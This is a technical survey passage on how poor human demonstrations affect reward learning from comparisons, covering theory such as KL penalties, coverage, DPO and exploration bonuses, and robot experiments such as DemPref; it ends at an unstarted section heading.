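People often improve while giving demonstrations. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) simulated a person learning to move around a five-by-five grid with two rewarding squares. There were 25 possible rewards, so the true one started with a probability of 4%. After 181 demonstrations, a robot that assumed the person's skill was constant gave the true reward a probability barely above 4%, on average over 150 runs. It did about as badly when it assumed that an experienced person was still learning.

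An average of about 4% could mean that the robot learned almost nothing in any run, or that it was confidently wrong in most of them. Comparisons would fix a lack of learning quickly and confident errors slowly, but neither problem would be permanent unless the robot stopped asking for comparisons.

The robot needed only a roughly correct model of how the person learns to avoid most of the problem. Giles and Chan varied a parameter that controls how the simulated person learns from later rewards. When its true value was 0.5, the robot assigned the true reward a probability of at least 20% for any assumed value from 0 to 0.8. Early demonstrations misled the robot most when it assumed the person's skill was constant, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them.

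A learner's changes in behaviour can also be evidence of their preferences. Suppose a person presses one of two buttons, each equally likely to produce an apple or a banana. An expert's choices reveal nothing about which fruit they prefer. If a beginner gets a banana and then switches buttons, this suggests they wanted an apple.

### Features missing from the reward

All the errors so far leave the true reward among the learner's hypotheses. If the true reward depends on something the learner doesn't measure, it isn't among them, and no amount of feedback can make the learner's belief correct. With a fixed mix of questions, the learner settles on the reward whose predictions come closest to the person's answers.

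Suppose a person gives a robot 1 point for taking a fast route and subtracts 3 points if it passes the cat. The robot measures speed but not distance from the cat, and the fast route passes the cat in half of its questions. With a coefficient of 1, the person chooses the fast route 73% of the time when it avoids the cat and 12% of the time when it doesn't, or about 43% overall. The robot's weight on speed settles at about −0.3, so it concludes that the person slightly dislikes speed. More questions make the robot more certain of this. If the fast route passed the cat in a quarter of the questions, the weight would settle at about +0.3.

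A robot with good demonstrations has the same blind spot, so the poor demonstrations don't cause this lasting shortfall. They can still have a lasting effect if they change which questions the robot asks. A robot that chooses questions based on its current belief may ask about the cat's surroundings more often after one set of demonstrations than after another, and so settle on a different wrong reward. Demonstrations can also have a lasting effect if engineers use them to decide which features to measure.

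Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested how well it works for a learner to choose its own questions when its model of a person's preferences is wrong. They simulated people making moral choices, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney, and a learner that modeled their preferences as a weighted sum of features. They compared two ways of choosing informative questions with choosing questions at random.

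When the simulated people used features that the learner lacked, accuracy fell, and the advantage of chosen questions over random ones shrank. Chosen questions sometimes did worse than random ones when people used a short series of if-then rules instead of a weighted sum and the learner had only a few features. This also sometimes happened when people changed their preferences completely partway through and there were ten features. In both cases, the learner chose its questions poorly because its model was wrong. Keswani and colleagues expect the learner to recover eventually from a change of preference, but its model will still be a weighted sum rather than a set of rules, however many questions it asks.

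### Estimating the demonstrator's skill

One remedy is to measure a person's skill before interpreting their demonstrations. Ghosal and colleagues gave people a known goal, watched how well they pursued it, and chose the coefficient that best explained their behaviour. They tested this with seven people demonstrating routes through a slippery grid world. The fitted coefficient led to better rewards from demonstrations than the default of 1, and did no worse on comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request, because a robot that overrates demonstrations may request more of them when it should request comparisons.

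When Ghosal and colleagues gave simulated people the same coefficient for demonstrations and comparisons, demonstrations were more informative at high values and comparisons at low ones. This is evidence against always collecting demonstrations first. But one coefficient can't describe every kind of mistake. Fitting it helped with short-sighted people but not with optimistic ones, whose best-fitting coefficient varied more from one goal to another.

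Measuring skill this way requires people to pursue a goal that isn't their own. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that without a known reward for calibration, the data can't identify the coefficient. The choice formula depends only on the coefficient multiplied by the reward, so doubling one and halving the other changes no predictions. Fixing the scale of the reward removes this ambiguity but doesn't show whether a repeated error is a preference.

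Another approach is to set a limit in advance on how poor the demonstrator might be. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) studies which rewards remain possible under such limits. A looser limit leaves more rewards for comparisons to distinguish, but one that is too strict can exclude the true reward. Comparisons chosen only to decide among the remaining rewards could never bring it back.

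A person may also be skilled at one part of a task and careless about another. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), an earlier paper by Merker, Walker and Bobu, gives each feature its own rationality coefficient. The robot asks for more demonstrations that focus on the neglected features, and uses separate coefficients for those demonstrations because the person is now paying attention to these features.

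### Correcting the prior before asking questions

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues replaced those extra demonstrations with comparisons. Their program sorts features into three groups: well taught, neglected and irrelevant. It finds the neglected features from patterns of variation in the demonstrations, and uses a language model to identify the irrelevant ones. It then keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about well-taught features, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and pulls the weights of irrelevant ones towards zero.

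Merker and colleagues tested this on simulated arms carrying a kitchen utensil or a cup of coffee, with one or two neglected features. On average, the corrected prior led to 13.0% more reward than the ordinary demonstration prior after 5 questions, and 11.3% more after 10. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after 4 questions. If the ordinary prior delays learning, the gap should be widest early on, as it was here, but 10 questions are too few to show whether it closes completely.

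The correction can also do harm. When the program wrongly marked a well-taught feature as neglected, it threw away good evidence, and the robot lagged behind one that had the correct groups until the answers replaced that evidence. Marking an important feature as irrelevant should also only delay learning, because the pull towards zero is finite.

In a study with 12 people, the corrected prior again improved the learned reward after 10 questions. Telling people which neglected feature to concentrate on also improved it, and the two together worked best. However, the demonstrations came from a simulated demonstrator rather than the participants, and the researchers gave the program the correct groups. The study therefore shows that a correct diagnosis is useful, but not that the program can diagnose people's own mistakes.

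Directing people's attention to particular features can create a lasting limit on what a robot learns from their feedback. In simulation, a robot with the ordinary prior that always directed attention to the neglected features levelled off at a lower performance than one that gave no directions. The answers it received contained no information about how to balance those features against others, or about preferences it had wrongly inferred for irrelevant features. More questions of the same kind couldn't provide that information, so the robot would eventually have to ask people to consider all the features.

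Merker and colleagues also tested the learned rewards on a real robot arm carrying a knife near a stove and a cat. After 10 questions, the ordinary prior still led the arm too close to whichever of the two the demonstrations had neglected, while the corrected prior kept it clear of both. When the demonstrations had neglected the direction of the blade instead, both priors did well. The robot's library of movements contained many blade directions but few routes that avoided both the cat and the stove, so useful questions about distance were rarer.

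The program settles on its diagnosis before the first question, and Merker and colleagues leave revising it to later work. With the keyboard-controlled arm, it would be simple to check the diagnosis against the person's answers. After three jerky demonstrations, the robot's odds are 403 to 1 that the person dislikes smoothness. It therefore gives a chance of only about 1 in 600 that the person will prefer the smooth movement four times in a row, whereas a robot starting at even odds would give 30%. If the person does choose it all four times, the poor prediction suggests that the robot misinterpreted the demonstrations. If the robot keeps them as evidence, the four answers bring its odds to only 7.4 to 1 in favour of smoothness. If it discards them, the odds are about 3,000 to 1.

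## Limits on which behaviours are tried

A learner can have an exact model of what a person wants and still perform badly because it never tries the behaviour that the person would like best. Demonstrations often determine which behaviours it tries. A strict rule may limit its search to policies close to the imitated one, or a penalty may discourage distant policies. Even without either, the starting policy may produce good behaviour so rarely that nobody ever sees it.

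### Searching only near the imitated policy

Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, designed a program called BRIDGE that uses demonstrations to rule out policies before it asks for any comparisons. It works in three steps:

1. BRIDGE imitates the demonstrator by finding the policy that makes the demonstrated actions most probable.
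2. It draws a boundary around the imitated policy and discards everything outside. It measures how far apart two policies are by their Hellinger distance, which is 0 if they produce the same trajectories equally often and 1 if they have no trajectories in common. With n demonstrations, the boundary's radius shrinks roughly as 1/√n.
3. It asks for comparisons between trajectories from the remaining policies, choosing the pair of policies whose comparison it is most uncertain about.

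Macuglia and colleagues proved a bound on BRIDGE's regret, or total lost reward, over T comparisons. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, it is

regret ≤ √T × √log(1 + T/n) + √T / √(nγ)

Here γ is the probability of the rarest combination of situation and action that the demonstrator ever reaches. With 200 comparisons and a γ of 0.05, increasing the demonstrations from 20 to 2,000 cuts the right-hand side from about 36 to about 6. With unlimited demonstrations, it falls to zero.

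The proof assumes that the demonstrator's policy is the best policy. Under that assumption, the comparisons only need to make up for a shortage of demonstrations, and a tighter limit on which behaviours are tried is always an advantage.

If the demonstrator is not optimal, a tighter boundary can exclude the best policy. Suppose the demonstrator's policy is a distance d from the best one, and the boundary around the imitated policy has radius c/√n. BRIDGE sets this radius so that the boundary almost certainly contains the demonstrator's policy, which puts the imitated and demonstrator's policies within c/√n of each other. The best policy is then at least d − c/√n from the imitated one, so it falls outside the boundary when d − c/√n is greater than c/√n, or equivalently when n is greater than 4c²/d².

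For example, if c = 2 and d = 0.5, the radius with 4 demonstrations is 1 and the boundary excludes nothing. With more than 64 demonstrations, the boundary excludes the best policy. No number of comparisons can then recover that policy, because BRIDGE never shows the judge anything from outside the boundary. Unlike most of the problems in the previous sections, this one appears only when there are enough demonstrations.

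The same mathematics limits how much the comparisons can improve on imitation. Macuglia and colleagues proved that the average features of any two policies inside the boundary differ by at most an amount proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Since the reward is a weighted sum of those features, the maximum improvement over the imitated policy's reward also shrinks as 1/√n, so four times as many demonstrations halve it. This keeps regret low when the demonstrator is optimal, but it also keeps the learner close to the level of a poor demonstrator.

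Macuglia and colleagues tested BRIDGE on four simulated tasks: a five-state problem, a four-by-four grid, a two-jointed arm that reaches for a target, and a four-legged robot that must move forward. A program answered the comparisons using the true reward. In all four tasks, BRIDGE had lower total regret than both imitation alone and a preference learner without the boundary. However, the demonstrators were optimal policies in the two small tasks and fully trained ones in the other two, so these results don't show what happens with a consistently poor demonstrator. In the arm and four-legged tasks, even the learner without the boundary could choose only among copies of the imitated policy with random noise added.

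Two further tests address the problem more directly. On the arm task, shrinking the radius improved BRIDGE's performance until the boundary excluded the best policies, which made regret unavoidable. On the grid, Macuglia and colleagues replaced some of the demonstrator's actions with random ones and measured the share of policies left inside the boundary. With clean data, the share fell from 99.9% after 10 demonstrations to 8.0% after 1,000. When a fifth of the actions were random, 95.4% of policies remained even after 1,000 demonstrations.

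Random mistakes therefore left a wide range of policies to search, which makes them relatively harmless. A demonstrator who makes the same mistake every time is more dangerous, because their data look as consistent as a perfect expert's. The boundary would probably be just as tight as it is for an expert, but around the wrong policy. A designer could guard against this by setting a minimum radius, or by widening the boundary whenever the judge keeps preferring policies at its edge.

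### A penalty for leaving the imitated policy

Language-model developers more often use a KL penalty, which allows any policy but charges for moving away from the reference policy. The training objective is

average reward − λ × KL(π, π_ref)

KL is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers y that the new policy π gives, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give the standard formula for the best policy under this objective:

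π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

Here r(y) is the answer's reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula follows because the objective equals λ log Z minus λ times the KL distance between π and the policy in the formula. That distance is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical.

Suppose one answer has a reward of 1 and all others have a reward of 0. The table gives the probability of the rewarded answer after ideal training.

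| Probability under the reference policy | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 60% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures assume that the learner already knows the reward exactly, so more comparisons would not change them. Suppose the better answer starts with a probability of 1 in 100 after good demonstrations and 1 in 10,000 after poor ones. With λ at 0.2, its final probability is 60% after good demonstrations and 1.5% after poor ones, which leaves a permanent gap of about 0.59 in average reward.

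The designer can narrow the gap by lowering λ. Li and Yan cite 0.01 to 0.02 as the best values for InstructGPT. At 0.02, an advantage of one point multiplies an answer's odds by about 5 × 10²¹, so the penalty holds back only extremely improbable answers. Long answers can be that improbable. If each of 100 words has a probability of 60%, the exact sequence has a probability of about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. But the penalty's effect depends on the combined probability of all the equally good answers, which may be much higher.

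Another solution is to move the reference policy. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, analyse training in rounds, with each round's policy becoming the reference for the next. After t ideal rounds, an answer's probability is proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp(t × r(y)/λ)

where π_ref is the original reference policy. With λ at 0.2, the answer that started at 1 in 10,000 reaches 1.5% after one round, 69% after two and 99.7% after three. Resetting the reference therefore turns the lasting limit into a delay, although it also weakens the protection that the penalty gives against errors in the learned reward.

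Neither solution can raise the probability of an answer that starts at exactly zero, because both multiply the starting probability. Language models normally give every possible next word some probability, so exact zeros are rare unless the sampling software excludes the least likely words.

### Behaviour too rare to judge

The formula describes ideal training, but in practice a learner has to generate an answer before anyone can judge it. An answer with a probability of 0.0001 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 samples, and the learner needs about 23,000 samples for a 90% chance. One appearance may not be enough, since a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model prefers an answer that is one point better only 73% of the time.

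Huang and colleagues measure coverage by the average number of answers a policy must generate to produce one of the best:

C = average over prompts of 1 / (probability of a best answer)

A low C means good coverage, but a few difficult prompts can dominate the average. If a model finds a best answer half the time on 99 prompts but only once in 10,000 tries on the hundredth, C is about 102.

Chen and colleagues argue in *The Coverage Principle* (2025) that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for later training to succeed. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested the effect of coverage by training models to produce a particular quotation under a sparse reward. A model that began with about a 3.5% chance of producing the quotation made no progress for 40 steps and then learned to do so. A smaller model that began at about 0.5% never learned.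 The two models differed in more than their starting probabilities, so this comparison can't establish an exact threshold.

A learner can sometimes work out that an answer is good without seeing it. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Suppose judges compare only the first two and prefer the second. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the third answer must beat the second by as much as the second beats the first. Comparisons between mediocre answers can therefore point to a better one, as long as the features capture what makes it better.

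Training can also make a good answer rarer than it was at the start. Suppose a model gives the best answer 10% of the time, a fairly good one 80% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. The average reward is 0.82. In REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, the score that determines an answer's probability changes in proportion to

probability × (reward − average reward)

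This is 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.018 for the best answer and 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064 for the fairly good one. The fairly good answer gains more because the model gives it more often, and the probability of the best answer falls even as the average reward rises.

Huang and colleagues proved that this effect can be extreme. In their construction, a best answer is common at first, with C no higher than 6, but becomes exponentially rare during training. The model eventually recovers, but the number of steps it needs grows exponentially as the permitted shortfall in reward shrinks. A KL penalty towards a fixed reference doesn't prevent the collapse, because any penalty weak enough to allow near-perfect performance is too weak to stop it. Resetting the reference allows a stronger penalty in each round. If each round's training is accurate enough, then on most prompts the model continues to give best answers at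 least half as often as it did at the start.

### Comparisons collected before or during training

The effect of poor coverage depends on when the learner generates its answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference policy.

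Suppose the reference policy gives each of two equally good answers half the time and never gives a third. Nobody has judged the third answer, so DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of the first two answers' probabilities. A policy that gives the first two 45% of the time each and the third 10% of the time therefore fits the comparisons as well as the reference policy does. So does a policy that gives the first two 5% of the time each and the third 90% of the time.

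Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs global coverage to rule out such failures. The reference policy must give every possible answer, good or bad, at least some minimum probability. RLHF needs only local coverage, where the reference policy must cover the policies within a limited KL distance of itself. This is because RLHF applies the KL penalty to new answers that the policy generates during training, so the penalty rises when the policy drifts towards answers the reference policy rarely gives.

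They also combined the two approaches by adding to DPO a KL penalty on newly generated answers. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarised online posts, this raised the summaries' win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. It also kept the policy closer to the reference.

This kind of RLHF avoids answers that nobody has judged, but it doesn't discover better answers. Its reward model is still trained on a fixed set of comparisons, and its policy still can't give an answer that the reference policy never gives. Collecting new comparisons between the answers the policy now produces can improve coverage.

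Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse a version of DPO that does this in rounds. If the first batch is large enough, the updated policy covers the target better than the starting policy did. Its next batch of answers is then more informative, which improves the policy again. Leaving out constants, the number of comparisons needed is about

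- C × log(1/ε) with new answers in every round
- C/ε² with answers from the starting policy only

Here ε is the permitted error in the policy's parameters, and C measures how poorly the starting policy covers the target. With C at 10,000 and ε at 0.01, training takes about 46,000 comparisons with new answers and 100 million with a fixed starting policy. The error eventually disappears in both cases, so the poor start causes a delay, which is about two thousand times longer with the fixed policy. New answers don't shrink the first batch, which must still contain roughly C comparisons. Because the target is the best policy under the KL penalty, the permanent gap caused by the penalty remains.

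Kim and colleagues also propose using features to choose some of the answers to compare, so that those answers differ in informative ways. In their model, this removes the dependence on the starting policy's coverage, and the learner needs only two rounds.

### Bonuses for trying unfamiliar answers

If a learner asks only about answers it already tends to give, it may take an extremely long time to find a rare one. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved this for DPO with new comparisons in every round, even when there are only two possible answers. For some reference policies, there is a substantial chance that every policy the learner produces stays at least 1/8 short of the best penalised reward for

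½ × exp(1/(8λ)) rounds

The worst case is about 134,000 rounds when λ is 0.01 and 36 billion when λ is 0.005. A weaker penalty increases the number of rounds because the ideal policy can then favour answers that the reference policy almost never gives. Such an answer should dominate under the formula for the ideal policy, but the learner has to find it first.

The proposed solution, XPO, adds an exploration bonus to DPO. The bonus shifts probability from answers the reference policy tends to give towards less familiar ones. Comparisons then show which of these unfamiliar answers are good, so the learner can keep the improvements and discard the rest.

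XPO needs a number of rounds proportional to C*/ε², where ε is the permitted shortfall in penalised reward. C* measures how well the best possible sampling policy covers the answers, rather than how well the reference policy does. With two possible answers, a policy can try each half the time, so C* is at most 2 however rarely the reference policy gives the better answer. A badly trained starting policy therefore adds far fewer rounds than it would if C* measured the reference policy's coverage. The guarantee still requires the reference policy to give every answer some probability, and it weakens exponentially as the range of rewards grows.

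Xie and colleagues also tested XPO on a language model with eight billion parameters, using another model as the judge. After three rounds, the model scored 29.4 on a chat benchmark, compared with 27.3 for the same training without the bonus. On another benchmark, the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. They warn that repeated runs can differ by three to four points, so these gains could be due to chance.

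A poor reference policy can also make the comparisons less informative. XPO compares each new answer with one from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy nearly always gives an answer worth 0, and the learner needs to choose between answers worth 8 and 10. The judge prefers the worse of these to the reference answer 99.97% of the time and the better one 99.995% of the time, so the learner can barely tell them apart. In a direct comparison between the two, the judge would choose the better one 88% of the time.

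Li and Yan proved that a learner using this kind of comparison can remain short of the best policy for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. With a range of 10, this can be about 11,000 rounds. The proof guarantees only a small shortfall, and only with a probability of at least 1 in 64, so it doesn't show that typical training runs fail. They instead compare answers from the current policy with answers from the previous round's policy. As the policies improve, the comparisons become closer and more informative. They proved that this avoids the exponential growth in rounds for problems with a single prompt. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) uses the same pairing of current and previous policies, and extends exploration bonuses to penalties other than KL.

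Exploration bonuses are not always necessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives guarantees for a learner that acts on its best current estimate of people's preferences, without a bonus. For a fixed set of comparisons, those guarantees depend on how well the data cover the answers the learner has to evaluate. A bonus is therefore most useful when poor demonstrations have left good answers out of the data.

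### How the starting model bounds the cost of searching

Exploration can reduce the number of judgments people have to make without reducing the number of answers a computer has to generate. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate these two costs. In their model, a learner can find a nearly ideal policy with a modest amount of feedback even if the starting model has poor coverage. But the number of answers it must generate is at least on the order of the smaller of two quantities:

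- the largest factor by which the ideal policy raises any answer's probability
- exp(R/λ), where R is the range of rewards

For the answer that starts at a probability of 1 in 10,000, the first quantity is about 6,900 when λ is 0.1, because the answer's probability rises to 69%. When λ is 0.2, the probability rises to only about 1.5%, so the quantity is about 146. The stronger penalty makes the search easier because the ideal policy then rarely gives the better answer.

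Foster and colleagues designed SpannerSampling, an algorithm that comes close to these limits. It needs little feedback because it uses the starting model to narrow the search, but the number of answers it generates still depends on coverage. They also proved that changing only the training objective, as XPO does, cannot achieve both little feedback and manageable computation. Their setup uses numerical rewards, but the method also works with preference comparisons.

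A computer can easily generate 10,000 answers, but if a good answer has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, finding it by sampling is impossible in practice, even though enough samples would eventually produce it.

Such small probabilities are likely when answers are long. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study answers with N steps and k choices at each, where an automatic check accepts only one complete answer. If the starting model finds the correct answer with probability α, the number of checks needed grows in proportion to 1/α. If the model does no better than guessing, α is 1/kᴺ. With 10 choices at each of 20 steps, that is one chance in 10²⁰. They prove that in the worst case no method relying on checks of complete answers can avoid needing this many checks, a limit they call the base model barrier. Later sections cover whether trained language models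 get past it in practice.

The learner needs far fewer checks if it can check each step as it goes. It then looks for one correct choice out of 10 at a time, so even guessing finds a complete answer in about 20 × 10 = 200 checks. The starting model also needs to be good only at choosing the next step, not at producing a whole answer. These results concern automatic checks, but people could give similar feedback by comparing partial answers, provided they can recognise a good beginning before seeing where it leads.

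## Robot experiments with simulated and human teachers

The theory so far suggests that a robot given a poor demonstration usually needs some extra comparisons, and that its learning is permanently limited only under particular conditions. Robot experiments directly measure how many extra comparisons it needs, but most are too short to show what the robot would eventually learn.

### One demonstration or three

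Palan and colleagues first tested DemPref with simulated people on three tasks: driving safely down a highway, Lunar Lander, and a simulated version of the Fetch arm's reaching task. The driving reward was based on the car's speed, heading, position in the lane and distance from other cars. For each task, the researchers chose one set of true weights, and a simulated person with those weights answered the robot's questions. The robot started with zero, one or three demonstrations and asked 25 questions, and the researchers ran each condition eight times.

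They scored the robot by the average cosine between the true weights and the weights it still considered possible. The score is 1 if the robot is certain of the right direction and averages 0 if it has no information about the direction.

One demonstration helped on every task. After one demonstration and 10 questions, the robot scored as well as a robot without demonstrations did after 30 questions on driving, 35 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the arm. A demonstration was therefore worth between 10 and 25 questions. (Two of these figures exceed the 25 questions in the stated design, so they must come from longer runs or from extending the curves.)

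The demonstrations came from a planning program that knew the true weights and searched for high-reward movements. They were probably much better than anything a person could produce with a keyboard.

Three demonstrations worked better than one on Lunar Lander, but on driving they did so only for about the first 10 questions. On the arm, three worked worse than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute the arm result to the greater difficulty of producing good demonstrations there. In their account, three demonstrations concentrated the robot's belief further from the truth, and the answers took longer to correct it.

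That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it. The researchers varied the number of demonstrations and inferred the difference in quality from the difficulty of the task. To isolate the effect of quality, they would have had to compare three good demonstrations with three bad ones on the same task.

DemPref's shortened version of Bayes' rule could produce a similar pattern even with perfect demonstrations. It favours weights that point in the same direction as the demonstration's measurements, which may differ from the direction of the true weights. Suppose the cosine between the two directions is 0.6, and one demonstration makes the weights it favours most 2.2 times as likely as the true ones. With three features, as on the arm, the robot starts with a score of about 0.27 after one demonstration. Three such demonstrations raise the starting score to 0.48 but make the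 wrong weights 11 times as likely as the true ones. The robot with three demonstrations therefore starts ahead but may fall behind later, because it has more to unlearn.

Either explanation implies that the demonstrations delay learning from preferences rather than permanently limit it. Palan and colleagues chose to use one demonstration in their later experiments. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their method that too many imprecise demonstrations may do harm, and they leave finding the best number to future research.

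### Keeping the demonstration among the options

When a robot with many joints searches for a good question to ask, it often ends up with two movements that look nothing like the task. According to the Stanford AI Lab account, people find it hard to choose consistently between such movements, and their answers can mislead the robot. Iterated correction was meant to guarantee at least one sensible option. The person ranks the demonstration alongside two new movements, and this repeats until a new movement ranks above the demonstration. If there are several demonstrations, the robot stores them all and draws one at random each time.

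Palan and colleagues tested this on driving and Lunar Lander. They generated 100 demonstrations for each task and kept the best and worst by the same cosine score. The "worst" demonstration was therefore the one that taught the robot least about the true weights, not necessarily the one that performed the task worst. The table gives the number of questions ordinary DemPref needed to match iterated correction after 10 questions.

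| Task | Demonstration | Questions needed without iterated correction |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Worst of 100 | far more than 25 |
| Driving | Best of 100 | about 20 |
| Lunar Lander | Worst of 100 | about 20 |
| Lunar Lander | Best of 100 | about 15 |

Iterated correction helped more when the demonstration was worse, and its advantage with the best demonstration on Lunar Lander was not statistically significant. Palan and colleagues attribute this to how DemPref picks questions, since it looks for movements that differ widely from one another. The robot is therefore unlikely to propose an improvement on an excellent demonstration, which would closely resemble the original, but it can more easily find improvements on a bad one.

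This fits awkwardly with the original purpose of iterated correction, because a bad demonstration is not a very sensible option. Part of the gain may have come from the rankings. Three movements can be ranked in six ways, so a ranking can carry up to 2.6 bits, while a choice between two carries at most one. If ordinary DemPref asked about pairs in the iterated-correction test, it got less information per question. In a separate experiment, a robot that received rankings of three movements learned as well as one that was told only which of five movements was the favourite.

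The table also can't show whether a robot given the worst demonstration catches up with one given the best. Each row measures ordinary DemPref against iterated correction from the same demonstration, so the score to match differs from row to row.

### Whether seeing the demonstration biases the judge

A person who sees their own demonstration in every question might judge the other movements differently because of it. The evidence on this is indirect, because simulated people answer according to the choice formula and can't be influenced this way, and Palan and colleagues left iterated correction out of their study with real people.

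Anchoring is the tendency for something seen early to pull later judgements towards it. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) recruited 312 people for an experiment in which participants saw an irrelevant number either before or after the information they needed for a numerical estimate. When the number came first, the average estimate moved 51% of the way from that number to the true value, compared with 68% when it came afterwards. A demonstration also comes before preference feedback, but estimating a number is quite different from choosing between two movements that are both in view.

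People can also judge an item by contrast with an earlier one, so that a mediocre option looks good after a bad one. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) had people rate the cuteness of a cute robot and a plain one. The cute robot averaged 4.29 when people saw it second and 3.71 when they saw it first, while the plain robot averaged 2.43 when second and 3.14 when first. The researchers suspect that people used the first robot as a baseline, though ratings varied a lot between people. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (2026) treats this contrast effect as a form of anchoring and shows in a mathematical model that presentation order alone can change which options voters approve.

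Direct comparisons may be less vulnerable to order effects. *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022) checked whether students who compared pairs of projects favoured the ones they had seen earliest or latest. It found no significant bias toward either (p = 0.91 for the latest). *Anchoring Bias in Online Voting* (Yang, Zhang and Zhou, 2012) found anchoring in online ratings, but it faded as people cast more votes between the anchor and the later rating.

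The robot study closest to iterated correction is *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024). People ranked movements on a screen and could keep one in a "Favorite" box for reference until they found a better one. The robot started without demonstrations, so the favourite was always one the robot had proposed.

The harm a bias would do depends on its form. If a bad demonstration makes both new movements look better by the same amount, the choice between them doesn't change, and the robot just replaces the demonstration sooner. Attachment to one's own demonstration is a bigger problem. Suppose a person overrates their demonstration's reward by one point. They will then choose a new movement that is truly one point better half the time instead of 73% of the time. The robot takes longer to replace the demonstration, and in the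 meantime it wrongly infers that the person likes whatever the demonstration did.

A person's attachment to the demonstration only delays learning if it ends when the demonstration leaves the screen, because it then biases a limited number of answers. If the person keeps judging every new movement by its resemblance to the demonstration, the attachment places a lasting limit on what their feedback can teach. Researchers could test which happens by showing the demonstration to half the participants and hiding it from the rest, while asking both groups the same questions.

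### The order and choice of questions

Bıyık and colleagues tested their theorem that demonstrations should come before questions on four simulated tasks, which were driving, the arm, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and an abstract system with six measurements. They drew 100 sets of true weights for each task. The robot asked 15 questions, and the simulated person could answer "about equal". Using the demonstration first led to slightly better scores than adding it afterwards, and both were clearly better than no demonstration, especially early on. The researchers used only one demonstration because the difference between the two orders nearly vanished with more.

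That demonstration was the highest-reward movement in a set of 500,000 randomly generated questions. It contained no steering errors, so the researchers raised the rationality coefficient for demonstrations from their usual 0.02 to 0.2. The experiment tests the order only for near-perfect demonstrations. If the demonstration were misleading, asking questions first might work better, because the robot would choose them from a uniform belief instead of a mistaken one.

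In 100 simulated runs per task, questions chosen by information gain taught the robot faster than questions chosen by volume removal and drew fewer wrong answers from the simulated people. Real people then answered 15 questions of each kind, with 15 people judging the driving and tossing tasks and 12 judging the physical arm. They found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. On driving and tossing, they also saw fewer pairs of movements they couldn't tell apart, and they preferred the movement the robot finally learned from those questions. None of these experiments involved poor demonstrations, but better questions shorten the recovery from one because every wrong answer lengthens it.

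Bıyık and colleagues also tested their rule for when the robot should stop asking questions. With 100 simulated people per task, the robot stopped close to the point where the information gained, minus a penalty for asking, was highest. They did not report a test that started from misleading demonstrations, the case in which the rule is most likely to stop the robot too early.

### People teaching a real arm

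In the study with the physical Fetch arm, each of the 15 participants taught the robot with two systems. With one, they gave five demonstrations, and the robot inferred a reward by Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. With the other, DemPref, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 questions. Palan and colleagues chose these amounts so that a simulated teacher would do about equally well with either system. They then trained a policy in simulation for each learned reward, ran three of its movements on the real arm in a new layout, and asked the participants to judge them.

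Participants thought the DemPref robot did the task better and would rather use DemPref again. Chance alone would produce preferences this strong about 2% of the time. Participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use, partly because they had to wait for each question.

Many of the robots taught by demonstrations alone never reached for the goal. They had learned to give too much weight to avoiding the block, so when the block stood closer to the robot in one of the new layouts, the penalty for passing it outweighed the reward for reaching the goal. This problem affected the DemPref robots much less, even though they also started from a clumsy demonstration.

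This is good evidence that 15 comparisons helped more than four extra keyboard demonstrations. It doesn't show what the one demonstration contributed, because no group used comparisons alone. Such a group might have done worse than DemPref, or better if the clumsy demonstration was misleading. We also can't tell from the participants' ratings how far either robot was from the best reward it could have learned. And because the researchers balanced the two systems using a simulated teacher, real people's clumsiness was bound to do more harm to the system that used five demonstrations.

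### When people do not want what they demonstrate

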